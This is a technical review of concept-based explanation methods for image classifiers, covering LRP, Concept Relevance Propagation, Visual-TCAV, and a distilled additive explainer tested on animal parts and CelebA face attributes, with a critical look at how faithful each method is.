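The match is calculated by comparing each filter's contribution in the tree with its contribution from the picture's own gradient, and dividing the smaller by the larger. Contributions with opposite signs count as 0. The score error is given as a percentage of the highest score in the data.

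The leaves match perfectly by construction, because Zhang and colleagues treat g·x as the correct answer and each leaf uses the same g. This match therefore cannot show that g·x is the right way to divide the score.

In the second layer, three or four modes classify pictures almost as well as the network does, but a match of 0.22 means that their filter contributions usually differ greatly from the gradient's. Part of the mismatch is deliberate, because the modes switch off minor filters. Still, the result shows that a simple model can predict a network's decisions well but estimate each filter's contribution poorly.

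The leaves have the lowest accuracy even though they reproduce the scores of their own pictures exactly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the tree's design, which is based on patterns among pictures of the animal, with little regard for other images. Weights copied from a single picture of a bird can give a high score to a picture of something else.

Even a detailed tree can match the gradient poorly. On CUB200-2011, a collection of about 11,800 bird photographs, the match for VGG16 was only 0.37 at the tree's hundredth layer, probably in part because each of the 430 modes there covered many photographs.

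The researchers also compared the contributions of bird parts with the effect of removing the corresponding filters from the network. This test is more independent because it doesn't depend on g·x being correct. At the second layer, the error was 2.8% of the average score for the breast, 1.3% for the nape, 0.5% for the tail and 0.4% for the forehead. These errors are small, but the formula averages the signed differences over all images, so overestimates in some images can cancel underestimates in others.

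The pie charts by Zhang and colleagues require similar caution, because the percentages leave out the signs of the part contributions. Zhang and colleagues also add up the filters' contributions for each part before removing the sign, so a part with strong positive and negative contributions can appear unimportant because they cancel out.

The method also can't explain residual networks such as ResNet50, because the filter loss doesn't work with their skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers.

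### Sharing out relevance layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique from 2015, divides a score by working backwards through the network. The amount assigned to each neuron is its relevance. At the output, the relevance is the score itself. Each neuron's relevance then goes to its inputs in proportion to their effect on its activation:

R(i←j) = (z_ij ÷ z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the activation of input i multiplied by the weight that connects it to j, and z_j is the sum of these products over all inputs. An input that feeds several neurons receives relevance from each of them, and its own relevance is the total.

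Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2, and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to its activation, so that z_j = 2. The first input receives 3 ÷ 2 = 150% of the relevance, or 3. The other receives −1 ÷ 2 = −50%, or −1. The two amounts still add up to 2, so the rule redistributes the relevance without changing the total. This property is called conservation. If it holds at every layer, the relevances in any layer add up to the score.

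Individual amounts can be very large even when their total is conserved. If the inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the shares would be 3,000% and −2,900%. A relevance of 2 would become 60 and −58. To prevent this, researchers often add a small number, ε, to the size of the sum before dividing by it; *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001. A larger ε gives smaller amounts but loses more of the total relevance. With ε = 0.1, the inputs would receive 30 and −29, and half of the original 2 would be lost.

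The network's bias terms also affect the total relevance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows that relevance is conserved when there are no biases. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) gives the same condition for exact conservation and suggests training a network with its biases set to zero, though this is rarely an option for people who want to explain an existing CNN.

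The flying bird's score of 7 comes from a neuron that receives 9 from the wing, −1 from the head and −1 from the constant. If the constant counts as an input, LRP assigns these amounts, which match the gradient contributions and b in the table. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that LRP matches the gradient contributions in all networks built from ReLUs and similar functions, if the calculation includes the constants and ε is close to zero. The basic rule therefore has the same weaknesses as the gradient, including contributions that change sign when a ReLU closes.

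Whether LRP is equivalent to gradient times input depends on the type of nonlinear function. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP replaces the slope of each function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU with a positive input, both are 1. For a curved function, the slope and the ratio can differ, and LRP then gives a different answer from gradient times input.

Other rules deliberately depart from the gradient. One shares relevance only among inputs that raised the neuron's activation. In the example with inputs of 3 and −1, the first input would receive all of the 2 and the second would receive nothing. Both this rule and the basic rule conserve relevance, but only the basic rule shows which inputs lowered the activation.

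*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) recommends the positive-only rule for layers with ReLUs, but calls such rules heuristic. It also notes that the rule with ε can't assign relevance to an input of zero. A filter that did not respond therefore receives no relevance, even if a response would have changed the class score.

### Following one filter

An LRP heatmap combines the relevance from all filters, so like other heatmaps, it doesn't show how much each filter contributed. Achtibat and colleagues' Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) produces a separate heatmap for each filter. It propagates a class score back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every filter except one to zero, and continues to the pixels. If relevance is conserved between that layer and the pixels, the values in the heatmap add up to the filter's contribution.

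Suppose "dog" scores 10, and the relevance in a late layer is 4 for a fur filter, 1 for an eye filter and 5 for all the others combined. The fur heatmap then adds up to 4 and the eye heatmap to 1. In Achtibat and colleagues' example of a dog, fur was more relevant than the eye, but the combined heatmap did not make this obvious.

Adding up the values within one region shows which filters mattered there. For the Northern Flicker, a filter that responds to red spots was among the most relevant on the head and the second most relevant in part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe.

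The same calculation can trace a filter's relevance to filters in the layer below. Achtibat and colleagues named one VGG16 filter "animal on branch" and examined it in a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. The filter's relevance came partly from filters for horizontal wood and knobby brown surfaces, and partly from filters for bright feathers and threads. Labelling this filter "bird" would attribute some of the branch's contribution to the bird.

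However, adding relevance from different layers would count the same points twice, because each layer accounts for the whole score. For example, the points assigned to "animal on branch" are the same points that are divided between wood and feathers in the layer below.

CRP with signed relevance can also distinguish the concepts that are present in an image from those that contribute to the score. Achtibat and colleagues studied four filters that all respond to buttons or keys. In a picture of a remote control, two filters for round buttons contributed positively to "remote control", a filter for keyboard keys contributed negatively, and a fourth filter, which responds to both shapes, contributed nothing. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth filter mattered for "typewriter keyboard". A report based on activation would have listed all four filters as evidence for whichever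 class the network chose.

Relevance can also help people name filters. Relevance Maximization collects the images in which a filter contributes most to a particular class, rather than those that activate it most strongly. The examples can differ between classes, which helps when a filter serves several purposes. Choosing a name from these examples still requires human judgement.

CRP needs no labels or special training, and a heatmap takes about as long as one backward pass through the network. A drawback is that its basic unit is the filter. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each filter represents one concept, but acknowledge that several filters often encode a concept together. A user can keep a group of filters instead of one, but masking can't separate two concepts within a filter. For a filter like the one that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, the contribution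 would be correct for the filter as a whole but not for either concept alone.

### Concepts without their own filter

Visual-TCAV avoids this restriction by starting from a concept vector. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, wanted to turn TCAV's count of positive sensitivities into an amount for one image. Their method works at any layer that produces feature maps:

1. Collect example images of the concept, and subtract the average activations of random images from those of the examples. Averaging over positions leaves one number per filter, which measures how closely the filter is associated with the concept.
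2. Multiply the image's feature maps by these numbers and add them up. This gives a map of where the network detects the concept, scaled from 0 to 1.
3. Use integrated gradients to divide the class score among all the activations in the layer, with activations of zero as the reference point.
4. Add up the results, counting each activation according to its filter's association with the concept and the concept's presence at that position.

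Suppose the concept's presence at one position is 0.8. One filter has an association of 1 and an attribution of 0.3 there, and another has an association of 0.5 and an attribution of 0.2. The position adds 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.32 to the concept's contribution.

Integrated gradients works in some cases where the local gradient fails, such as the "a or b" score. The attributions it gives to activations also add up to the correct total in whichever layer the researcher chooses.

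That guarantee doesn't extend to concepts. De Santis and colleagues say they do not assume that concept contributions can be added, because concepts may overlap. "Spotted" and "dappled", for example, would probably be associated with many of the same filters, and each would receive full credit for them. The method also has no residual, so the results can't show how much of the score remains unexplained.

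The method is more useful for testing a specific suspicion. In one picture, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score. This plausibly explains the error, but all the other concepts together may still have supplied half or more of the score.

How much a concept contributes also depends on the layer. Contributions were usually largest in the last layer, but in some networks "dimples" and "spherical" contributed more to "golf ball" in earlier layers. A figure for "dimples" is therefore hard to interpret unless the layer is given.

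De Santis and colleagues tested their method on five small networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Some training pictures included a coloured square with the object's initial, and the share of these pictures ranged from 0% to 100% across the networks. The researchers then put the wrong letters on new pictures. A fall in accuracy meant that a network relied on the letters; otherwise, it relied mainly on the objects. The contributions that the method calculated for objects and letters broadly matched these results. TCAV scores for the objects were very similar in four of the five networks, even though the objects' importance varied considerably.

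The test also produced a case that Visual-TCAV can't fully explain. The network trained entirely on tagged pictures ignored the Z and classified any picture without a C or T as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z a contribution of almost zero, but it couldn't show that the prediction depended on the absence of the other two letters, because it only assigns contributions to concepts where it detects them. For networks with more than two classes, it also discards negative attributions, so it can't show that a visible concept lowered a class's score. De Santis and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the work of collecting examples.

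### Contributions that need a correction

Doumanoglou and colleagues can give credit for an absent concept. They use both of a concept's directions, the one that reads it and the one that encodes it. At each position, they calculate

contribution = (w·s) × (presence in the image − presence at the reference point)

where w is the list of class weights and s is the encoding direction. The average over all positions is the concept's contribution before any correction. The reference point is again the artificial one where the prediction is uncertain. The method applies where the score is a weighted sum of averaged activations, so it doesn't need to follow the score through later ReLUs.

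If a concept lowers a class score, having less of it than the reference point raises the score. For example, if w·s = −2 and the concept's presence is 1 unit below the reference, its contribution is −2 × −1 = +2. In the main example, ResNet18 correctly classified a picture as a baseball field. The largest positive contributions came from the presence of a batter's box and a baseball stadium, and from the absence of a train and a forest road.

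The picture's score was 19.7, the reference point's was almost zero, and the residual was 0.28, or about 1.4% of the difference. This is much smaller than Zhou and colleagues' mean residual of 65.9%, but Doumanoglou and colleagues used 512 directions in a layer with 512 filters, which is enough to leave almost no residual whatever the directions represent. They learned the directions without labels and named them afterwards with *Network Dissection*, and only 407 of the 512 detectors passed its threshold. The small residual therefore shows that the directions cover the layer, but it doesn't show that nameable concepts explain the prediction.

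There is some evidence that the detectors and encoding directions are paired correctly. Doumanoglou and colleagues altered images to strengthen a detector's response and recorded how the activations changed. In about 90% of the cases they tested, the change had a similarity above 0.7 to the encoding direction they had learned for the same concept.

The pairs are still imperfect. If the direction used to measure "grass" isn't perpendicular to those that encode sky and wall, the measurement also picks up some sky or wall. The correction term compensates for this, and it can be larger than the contribution it corrects. For example, a correction of −0.5 changes grass's contribution from +0.3 to −0.2, which turns grass from evidence for the class into evidence against it.

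This happened to eight concepts in the baseball picture, including sky, wall, airplane and one of two directions named "grass". Doumanoglou and colleagues note that many of these contributions were close to zero before the correction. One of them was the train, yet its absence ended up among the four leading reasons for the prediction. Its importance apparently comes from the correction rather than the measured difference in presence.

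The heatmaps show contributions before the correction, but the numbers printed above them include it. A concept can therefore appear to support a class in its heatmap even when its number is negative. A careful report would give the values before and after the correction and treat the concept's effect as undecided if their signs differ.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What adds up | What it needs | Where it can mislead |
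|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one image | Contributions and b equal the score | The network and names for its filters | b may contain much of the score, and a small change in the image can reverse a sign |
| Decision tree | Contributions and a constant equal the tree's estimate of the score | Training with the filter loss, and a part name for each filter | The estimate can be accurate when the contributions are not |
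| CRP | Relevances equal the score, apart from losses to constants and ε | The network and names for its filters | The result depends on the propagation rule, and a filter may mix concepts |
| Visual-TCAV | Activations' attributions equal a difference in score, but concepts' contributions need not | Example images of each concept | Overlapping concepts receive the same credit twice, and evidence against a class is missing |
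| Direction pairs | Contributions, corrections and residual equal a difference in score | A suitable last layer, images for learning directions and labels for naming them | Corrections can reverse signs, and a small residual may include unnamed directions |

For an ordinary network whose filters have clear meanings, CRP is probably the most practical choice if the report includes the propagation rule and any relevance lost to constants. Visual-TCAV suits a question about one concept, such as whether spots caused a mistake, but its results should not go into a pie chart. When the concepts don't match single filters, direction pairs come closer to a complete account, but only if the unnamed directions are kept separate in the report.

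Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient-based explanations reflect a CNN more directly than explanations from a second model trained to imitate it. This is true of the leaves of their tree, which copy the gradient, but less so of the general modes, because the algorithm chooses their filters and constants by fitting the network's scores.

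## Training an additive model to explain the network

The bird report comes from just such a second model, which Chen and colleagues call the explainer.

### A sum whose weights change with the picture

The explainer approximates the target network's score for an image I as

score ≈ b + α₁(I)·y₁ + α₂(I)·y₂ + … + αₙ(I)·yₙ

Each y is a concept's detection score, which measures how strongly a detector responds to the concept in the image. Each α is a weight that the explainer computes for that image, and b is the same for all images. A concept's contribution is α·y. If the head has a detection score of 2 and a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 points.

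The detectors exist before training starts, so the explainer learns only b and how to set the weights. A 152-layer ResNet sets the weights, and in the experiments its input is the target network's top feature maps rather than the image. Because the weights depend on the image, the explainer can rely on the head for a standing bird and on the wing for a flying one, which a fixed set of weights would not allow.

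Chen and colleagues train the explainer by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The target network scores each training image, and training adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference between its score and the target's. A network with several classes needs a separate explainer for each class score.

The researchers deliberately train the explainer on images without labels. Suppose the target network mistakes a cat for a bird. An explainer trained on the correct label would give the image a low "bird" score, which would not explain the mistake. When the explainer is trained on the target network's own scores, it has to reproduce the high "bird" score and divide it among concepts.

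### Many divisions fit the same score

Suppose a picture's score is 5, the head detector gives 2, the wing detector gives 1, and b is 0. Any pair of weights with 2α₁ + α₂ = 5 reproduces the score exactly:

| Weights (head, wing) | Contributions | Shares in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 0 | 5, 0 | 100% head, 0% wing |
| 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 0% head, 100% wing |
| 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 80% head, 20% wing |

The squared difference is zero in every row, so distillation gives no reason to prefer one report to another.

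Adding more pictures doesn't determine the weights, because the explainer can use different weights for each picture. If the weights were fixed, a second picture with detection scores of 1 and 1 and a score of 3 would leave (2, 1) as the only solution. Because they can vary, (3, 0) and (0, 3) also fit the second picture. Each new picture therefore adds one equation and two unknowns, or 512 unknowns for a network with 512 filters. A single set of parameters has to produce the weights for every picture, which limits them somewhat, but a 152-layer network can still vary them widely.

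The same freedom makes a small residual less reassuring than it was for a linear score. Chen and colleagues treat this residual, the difference between the two networks' scores, as the part the concepts cannot represent. But a flexible enough explainer could match almost any score using one irrelevant concept, as long as that concept's detection score was not zero.

Training tends to produce an explainer that credits only a few concepts. When the target network uses many, Chen and colleagues call this biased interpretation. They compare it to overfitting because both arise when a model has more freedom than the data can constrain. If the target network in the example relies on both parts, the first two rows of the table are biased interpretations. But a short list can be correct. If the network ignored wings, "100% head" would be right and the 80/20 split would be wrong.

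Explainers trained by distillation alone assigned most of the credit to a few filters and ignored most of the filters that responded strongly. In the 2018 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the contributions were spread. For VGG-16, the entropy was 4.39 with distillation alone and 5.93 with their remedy. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even spread over about 81 and 377 of the 512 filters. The researchers call this measure indirect because it has no connection to the true contributions. An explainer that divided the credit evenly among all 512 filters, regardless of the image, would get the best possible result.

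### The gradient as a guide

To choose among the possible divisions, Chen and colleagues calculate rough weights for each image in advance, called prior weights, and penalise the explainer for departing from them:

objective = (target's score − explainer's score)² + (β ÷ √t) × mismatch between α and w

Here w is the list of prior weights, β is a constant chosen by the researchers, and t is the epoch number, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. With β = 10, the penalty is multiplied by 10 in the first epoch, 5 in the fourth and 1 in the hundredth. The researchers consider the prior weights too crude to follow closely, so they use them mainly to guide the early epochs and later put more emphasis on matching the score accurately.

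There are two ways to calculate the prior weights:

- **The concepts are the target network's own filters.** The prior weight of a filter is its averaged gradient, as in the decision trees.
- **The concepts are separate outputs that share a layer with the target score.** The researchers calculate what happens if they change the shared layer slightly in the direction that most raises the concept's detection score. The prior weight is the resulting change in the target score divided by the change in the detection score.

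The second calculation comes to

w = (G·C) ÷ (C·C)

where G is the gradient of the target score with respect to the shared layer, and C is the gradient of the concept's detection score. With G = (3, −1) and C = (1, 1), for example, w = 2 ÷ 2 = 1. A weakness is that a change that raises one concept usually affects others as well. If "goatee" and "moustache" depend on the same features in the shared layer, each receives the full effect of those features.

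If every concept should count in favour of the class, the researchers scale both lists of weights to add up to 1 and measure the mismatch with cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far two sets of shares differ. The explainer then ends with the function log(1 + eˣ), which keeps its weights positive. If weights may be negative, the researchers scale both lists to length 1 and measure the mismatch as the squared distance between them.

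Because both forms rescale the weights, the prior determines only their proportions. Suppose the prior weights for the picture in the table are 4 for the head and 2 for the wing. Of the weights that reproduce the score of 5, only (2, 1) have the same proportions, so the penalty selects the 80/20 report.

Multiplying the prior weights by the detection scores gives 8 and 2, which is also 80% and 20%. An explainer that fully agrees with the prior therefore gives the same percentages as gradient times presence. For the bird parts, such an explainer could also match the target's score by multiplying each picture's prior weights by the positive number that makes the total correct. Such a number exists whenever the score is above b and at least one concept with a positive prior weight is present.

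This makes it hard to see how training improves on the gradient. In 2018, Chen and colleagues called it "quite problematic" to assume that a feature's importance is proportional to its gradient. They accepted the assumption for Zhang and colleagues' decision trees, which summarise many pictures, but wanted something more accurate for a single picture. When the penalty fades, the remaining objective depends only on the total score, so it cannot distinguish a better division from a worse one with the same total. Any improvement has to be indirect. For instance, using a single network for all pictures may smooth out erratic gradients.

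### Explaining animals by their parts

The first experiment, which produced the bird report, covered six animals: birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. For each animal, the researchers used four types of CNN (AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16), trained with the filter loss to distinguish images of that animal from random images. The concepts were the filters in the top convolutional layer, 256 in AlexNet and 512 in the others. A filter's detection score was the sum of its activations over the feature map. A part's contribution was the total contribution of the filters that people had named after it.

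The researchers measured how well the explainers reproduced the target networks in several ways. One was to classify images with the explainer's score and compare its accuracy with the target's. Another was the entropy of the errors in the score, which is hard to interpret directly. The researchers assume that scores and errors follow bell curves. On that assumption, and with natural logarithms, the published entropies convert into the share of the scores' variance that the explainer fails to reproduce:

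| Target network | Target's accuracy | Explainer's accuracy | Variance missed without the prior | Variance missed with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.9% | 92.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| VGG-M | 94.2% | 93.6% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| VGG-S | 95.5% | 95.4% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| VGG-16 | 95.4% | 95.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

These are close matches, and the prior improved all four. But some of the variance is easy to reproduce, because much of it probably comes from the large gap between pictures of the animal and random pictures. An explainer could reproduce that gap and still miss the differences between one bird and another.

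For VGG-16, the explainer is slightly more accurate than the network it explains (95.6% against 95.4%). Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation may have removed features that the network had learned from unusual images. They also chose the explainer's decision threshold to maximise its accuracy, which may have helped. Higher accuracy is not an advantage in an explanation, because it means that the two networks disagree on some pictures. At these accuracies, they could give opposite answers on up to 9% of the pictures, if they never misclassify the same one.

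Reproducing the score is the easier half of the task, since many divisions do that equally well. To test the division itself, Chen and colleagues removed the activations of all the filters for one part of a dog, recorded how far the score fell, and repeated this for each part. They then scaled the drops to add up to the score:

true contribution = score × (drop for this part ÷ sum of the drops for all parts)

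For example, if the score is 10 and removing three parts one at a time lowers it by 8, 8 and 4, their true contributions are 4, 4 and 2. The error is the average difference between the explainer's figure for a part and its true contribution, divided by the average size of the score.

| Part of the dog | Distillation alone | With the prior, β = 10 | With the prior, β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.399 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
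| Mouth and nose | 0.267 | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| Ear | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Torso | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Leg | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Mean | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

This is the best evidence for the method, because the drops don't depend on the prior weights. The prior nearly halved the error for the eye and for the mouth and nose, where distillation alone did worst. With β = 10, it slightly increased the errors for the torso and the leg, but with β = 25, it lowered all five errors.

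The errors are still large. With β = 10, the setting the researchers give for all the explainers in this experiment, the five errors add up to 0.499, or half the average score. When one part gets too much credit, another usually gets too little, so roughly a quarter of the score is assigned to the wrong part. The equivalent figure is about 41% for distillation alone and 22% for β = 25. A difference of a few percentage points between two entries in the bird report is therefore not very meaningful, although the errors for birds could differ from those for dogs.

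The results also leave unclear how much the explainer itself contributes. A stronger prior gave a lower mean error, as one would expect if the gradient supplied most of the useful information. The published table doesn't include the error of the prior weights alone, which would be the natural comparison.

Other evidence for the division is weaker. The researchers calculated an entropy for the errors in individual filters' contributions, and the explainers trained with the prior did better than those trained without it on all four networks. But the researchers took a filter's true contribution to be its prior weight times its detection score, rescaled. Training with the prior pulls an explainer towards this same answer, which is never used in training the explainers without the prior. The comparison therefore shows that the prior's influence lasted until the end of training, but it doesn't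 show that the prior was right.

Agreement with Grad-CAM heatmaps does not independently confirm the explanations either, because the prior weights are the same kind of averaged gradients that Grad-CAM uses. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the heatmaps as proof that the explanations are correct.

The pie charts show every part contributing positively, as expected when the weights must be positive. The researchers justify this requirement by assuming that detecting a part of an animal must count towards detecting the animal, and they set negative prior weights to zero for the same reason. If a visible tail lowered the target network's score for "bird", the explainer would have to lower another part's contribution or leave an error in the score. The pie charts leave out b, so a negative b could also hide such evidence.

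In the appendix of the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues reported that different images had similar explanations, and concluded that each CNN used similar parts to classify them. This finding is in some tension with the reason for using image-specific weights. Their conclusion may be true, but an explainer that had learned nearly constant weights could produce the same pattern.

### Explaining one face attribute by 39 others

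The second experiment uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to predict all 40, then explained one output at a time using the other 39. They chose "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young" as targets because these describe a whole face, and local attributes such as "goatee" can help explain them. They took the prior weights from the second calculation, using a layer of 4,096 activations as the shared layer.

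Here both weights and detection scores can be negative. If the network finds no goatee, the detection score might be −3. With a weight of −0.5, the missing goatee contributes +1.5 to the target attribute. The method can therefore assign a contribution to the absence of a concept. In the experiment with animal parts, it can do so only if a detection score falls below zero.

The explainers did noticeably worse than in the first experiment. The last two columns again convert the published entropies into variance:

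| Target attribute | Target's accuracy | Explainer's accuracy | Variance missed without the prior | Variance missed with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 81.5% | 76.8% | 29% | 41% |
| Heavy makeup | 92.3% | 90.0% | 7% | 22% |
| Male | 98.7% | 97.8% | 3% | 4% |
| Young | 88.3% | 85.0% | 28% | 27% |
| Mean accuracy | 90.2% | 87.4% | – | – |

For "attractive", the explanation doesn't account for about two-fifths of the variation in the score, although the explainer's accuracy is only 4.7 percentage points lower than the target's. The prior made the match worse for three of the four attributes. Perhaps the gradients describe this network less well, or the prior was too strong. The researchers set β to 3,000, so the prior's factor is still 300 in the hundredth epoch, though its effect depends on the scale of the scores.

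Chen and colleagues also gave the explainer random selections of the attributes. The more attributes it had, the more closely it matched the network. They see this as a reason to choose concepts carefully, since leaving out a relevant one limits what the explainer can represent.

The face experiments included no test like the removal of the dog's parts. The evidence that the contributions are correct comes from the entropy measure, which treats the prior as the truth. A more basic problem is the word "contribution". The animal networks compute their scores from the filters, so removing a filter changes the score. The face network computes "goatee" and "attractive" side by side from the same layer. Neither output feeds into the other, so deleting the "goatee" output would leave the "attractive" score unchanged. The explanation can still be informative about how the outputs are related, but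 it doesn't describe steps in the network's calculation.

### How transparent is the sum?

The explainer's weights come from a 152-layer network, while the largest target network has 16 layers. In the animal experiment, this network helps to explain only the few layers after the top feature maps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer is a black box, but argue that adding up concept values "still ensures the high transparency of the explanation".

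The reply is partly convincing. A reader can see each contribution, check that the total comes close to the target's score, and compare the contributions with the effect of removing a part. But the reader cannot see why the head received a weight of 2 rather than 1. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, a weight of 2 also does not mean that detecting the head one unit more strongly would add 2 points, because the stronger detection could also change the weights.

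Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, anticipated this objection. They warn that without further constraints, a model whose weights depend on the input is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. Their networks also multiply concept scores by such weights, but to make the prediction itself rather than to match a separate target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes their work as a pioneering study of these weights.

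They penalise the difference between the model's actual gradient and the gradient it would have if the weights stayed constant. This makes the weights behave like those of an ordinary weighted sum near any given input. If the weight of the head concept is 2, a slight increase in its value should raise the score by about 2 points per unit. The prior in Chen and colleagues' method also uses gradients, but it constrains only the proportions of the weights, and its influence fades during training.

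An opaque explainer can even do the classifying itself. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together, one to select the important pixels and another to predict the class from those pixels. One of these methods, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit that reliably. The first network had recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

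Chen and colleagues' explainer can't do quite the same thing, because its detectors are fixed and it has no second network to decode a message. But it could recognise a bird from its feature maps and then assign weights that produce a high score, regardless of how much the named parts contributed to the target network's decision. The prior makes this less likely, but the additive form doesn't rule it out.

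Jethani and colleagues also prove that the methods they studied can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If troponin is high, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is low, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation can list the scan or the X-ray without mentioning troponin. The bird explainer has a similar gap. If it uses the sky behind a bird to decide that the wing should count more than the head, the sky affects every number in the report but is not listed.

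Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject complex explainers more generally. They argue that the model that maps concepts to a prediction should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a reader has to do. If it is complex, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the prediction.

Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 categories. They included the small trained network that Yeh and colleagues use to measure completeness. Given a perfect explanation, built from the ResNet-50's own final weights, the small network predicted the same class as the ResNet-50 for only 9% of the pictures. Given random concepts, it did so for 97.6%. A different training objective produced about 6% in both cases, so the high figure depends on how the network was trained. Still, the result shows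 that a trained model can reproduce almost all of a network's predictions from meaningless concepts. Kumar and Ahuja did not test Chen and colleagues' explainer, which has far more layers but also a prior to guide it.

Their alternative is a plain sum with no trained parameters, in which each concept has a fixed importance for each class. Under this stricter test, none of the seven existing methods they examined reproduced the target network well with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, predicted the same class as the network for 99.2% of the pictures but still assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. A simple sum is easier to follow but loses much of what the network computes. Chen and colleagues avoid that loss by letting the weights vary, but then the scores alone can't determine how to divide the prediction among the concepts.

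### Fixed curves instead of changing weights

Earlier work on distillation offers a compromise. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, explained networks that work with tables of data, such as medical records, as a sum of curves:

score ≈ h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

Each curve shows how much a feature adds to the score at each of its values. The curve can bend, but the same curve applies to every case. If a temperature of 39 degrees adds 0.5 to one patient's risk score, it adds 0.5 to every patient's. Because the explainer can't adjust its weights to fit each case, additional cases narrow down the possible curves.

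Tan and colleagues' method, like Chen and colleagues', learns from the target network's scores without labels. Tan and colleagues tested theirs more thoroughly by training two networks on an artificial formula whose true curves they knew. One network had two layers of 512 units and the other had a single layer of 8. The distilled curves matched the formula well for the large network and less well for the small one. They should match less well for the small network, because it had learned the formula less accurately and the curves are supposed to explain the network, not the data. Two features that had no effect on the formula had curves close to zero.

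In a test on bicycle rentals, the researchers added 1 to the number of bicycles whenever the humidity was between 55 and 65, and trained a new network on the altered data. The distilled curve for humidity rose by about 1 in that range.

Fixed curves poorly represent features that act together. When Tan and colleagues added joint effects to the formula, the typical error in reproducing the large network's score rose from about 0.08 to 0.35. One of these effects was x₁ × x₂, with both features ranging from −1 to 1. The curve for x₂ did not change, because positive and negative values of x₁ cancelled out on average. Yet when both features are 1, their product adds one point to the score. Chen and colleagues' explainer could account for that point by raising the weights for this case, but the score does not determine how to divide the point between the two features.

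Fixed curves also don't remove all the ambiguity. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting such sums, known as generalised additive models, directly to data. On records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, one model indicated no racial bias, while another with similar accuracy indicated strong bias. They differed because related features can stand in for one another. A model that leaves out race can pick up most of its effect through something like a postcode.

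Chang and colleagues compared two versions of one method that distribute credit among features differently. One version repeatedly improves the curve of whichever feature reduces the error most, so a few strong features get most of the credit. The other improves each feature's curve in turn, so weaker features can also get credit. The overall errors differed by only 0.5%, but the first version showed little or no effect of race and gender. Its error was also 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, although the data contained only 31 of them.

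The first version resembles biased interpretation, and taking the features in turn plays a role similar to the prior. The researchers recommend the version that spreads the credit because it is more likely to reveal a bias worth investigating. They admit there is no easy way to tell which version is closer to the true causes. The same uncertainty applies to explainers of CNNs, since a prior that keeps the credit from becoming too concentrated can still spread it too widely.

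*Additive Models Explained* (2025) questions the assumption that additive models are easy to explain. It examines how much computation various kinds of explanation require for these models, and finds that the amount depends heavily on the type of input and on the functions that the model adds up.

### Later explainers

*Explainable Person Re-Identification with Attribute-guided Metric Distillation* (2021), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, is the most direct successor, though it comes from a different group. It deals with systems that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. These systems calculate a distance between two pictures, and a small distance suggests that they show the same person. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an explainer to divide this distance among attributes such as a backpack, a hat or the colour of a coat. They cite the 2019 paper on biased interpretation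 and report that distillation alone would let a few dominant attributes account for most of the distance.

Their prior, however, comes from labels rather than gradients. It requires the explainer to assign more than a proportional share of the distance to attributes that only one of the two people has. If a quarter of the attributes differ, for instance, they should receive at least half of the distance. This is a sensible guess about why two people look different, but it contains no information about the network. If the network ignored backpacks, the prior would still push the explainer to credit a backpack that only one person was carrying. Chen and colleagues had left out labels in 2019 to avoid this kind of influence.

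The explainers reproduced distances with an average error of about 2%. For a network based on ResNet-50, searches ranked the right person first in 94.77% of cases using the original distances and 94.74% using the explainer's. To judge how the explainer divided each distance among attributes, the researchers checked whether the attributes that differed received the largest contributions. The prior trains the explainer to produce this pattern, so a good result is weak evidence of how the network itself uses the attributes.

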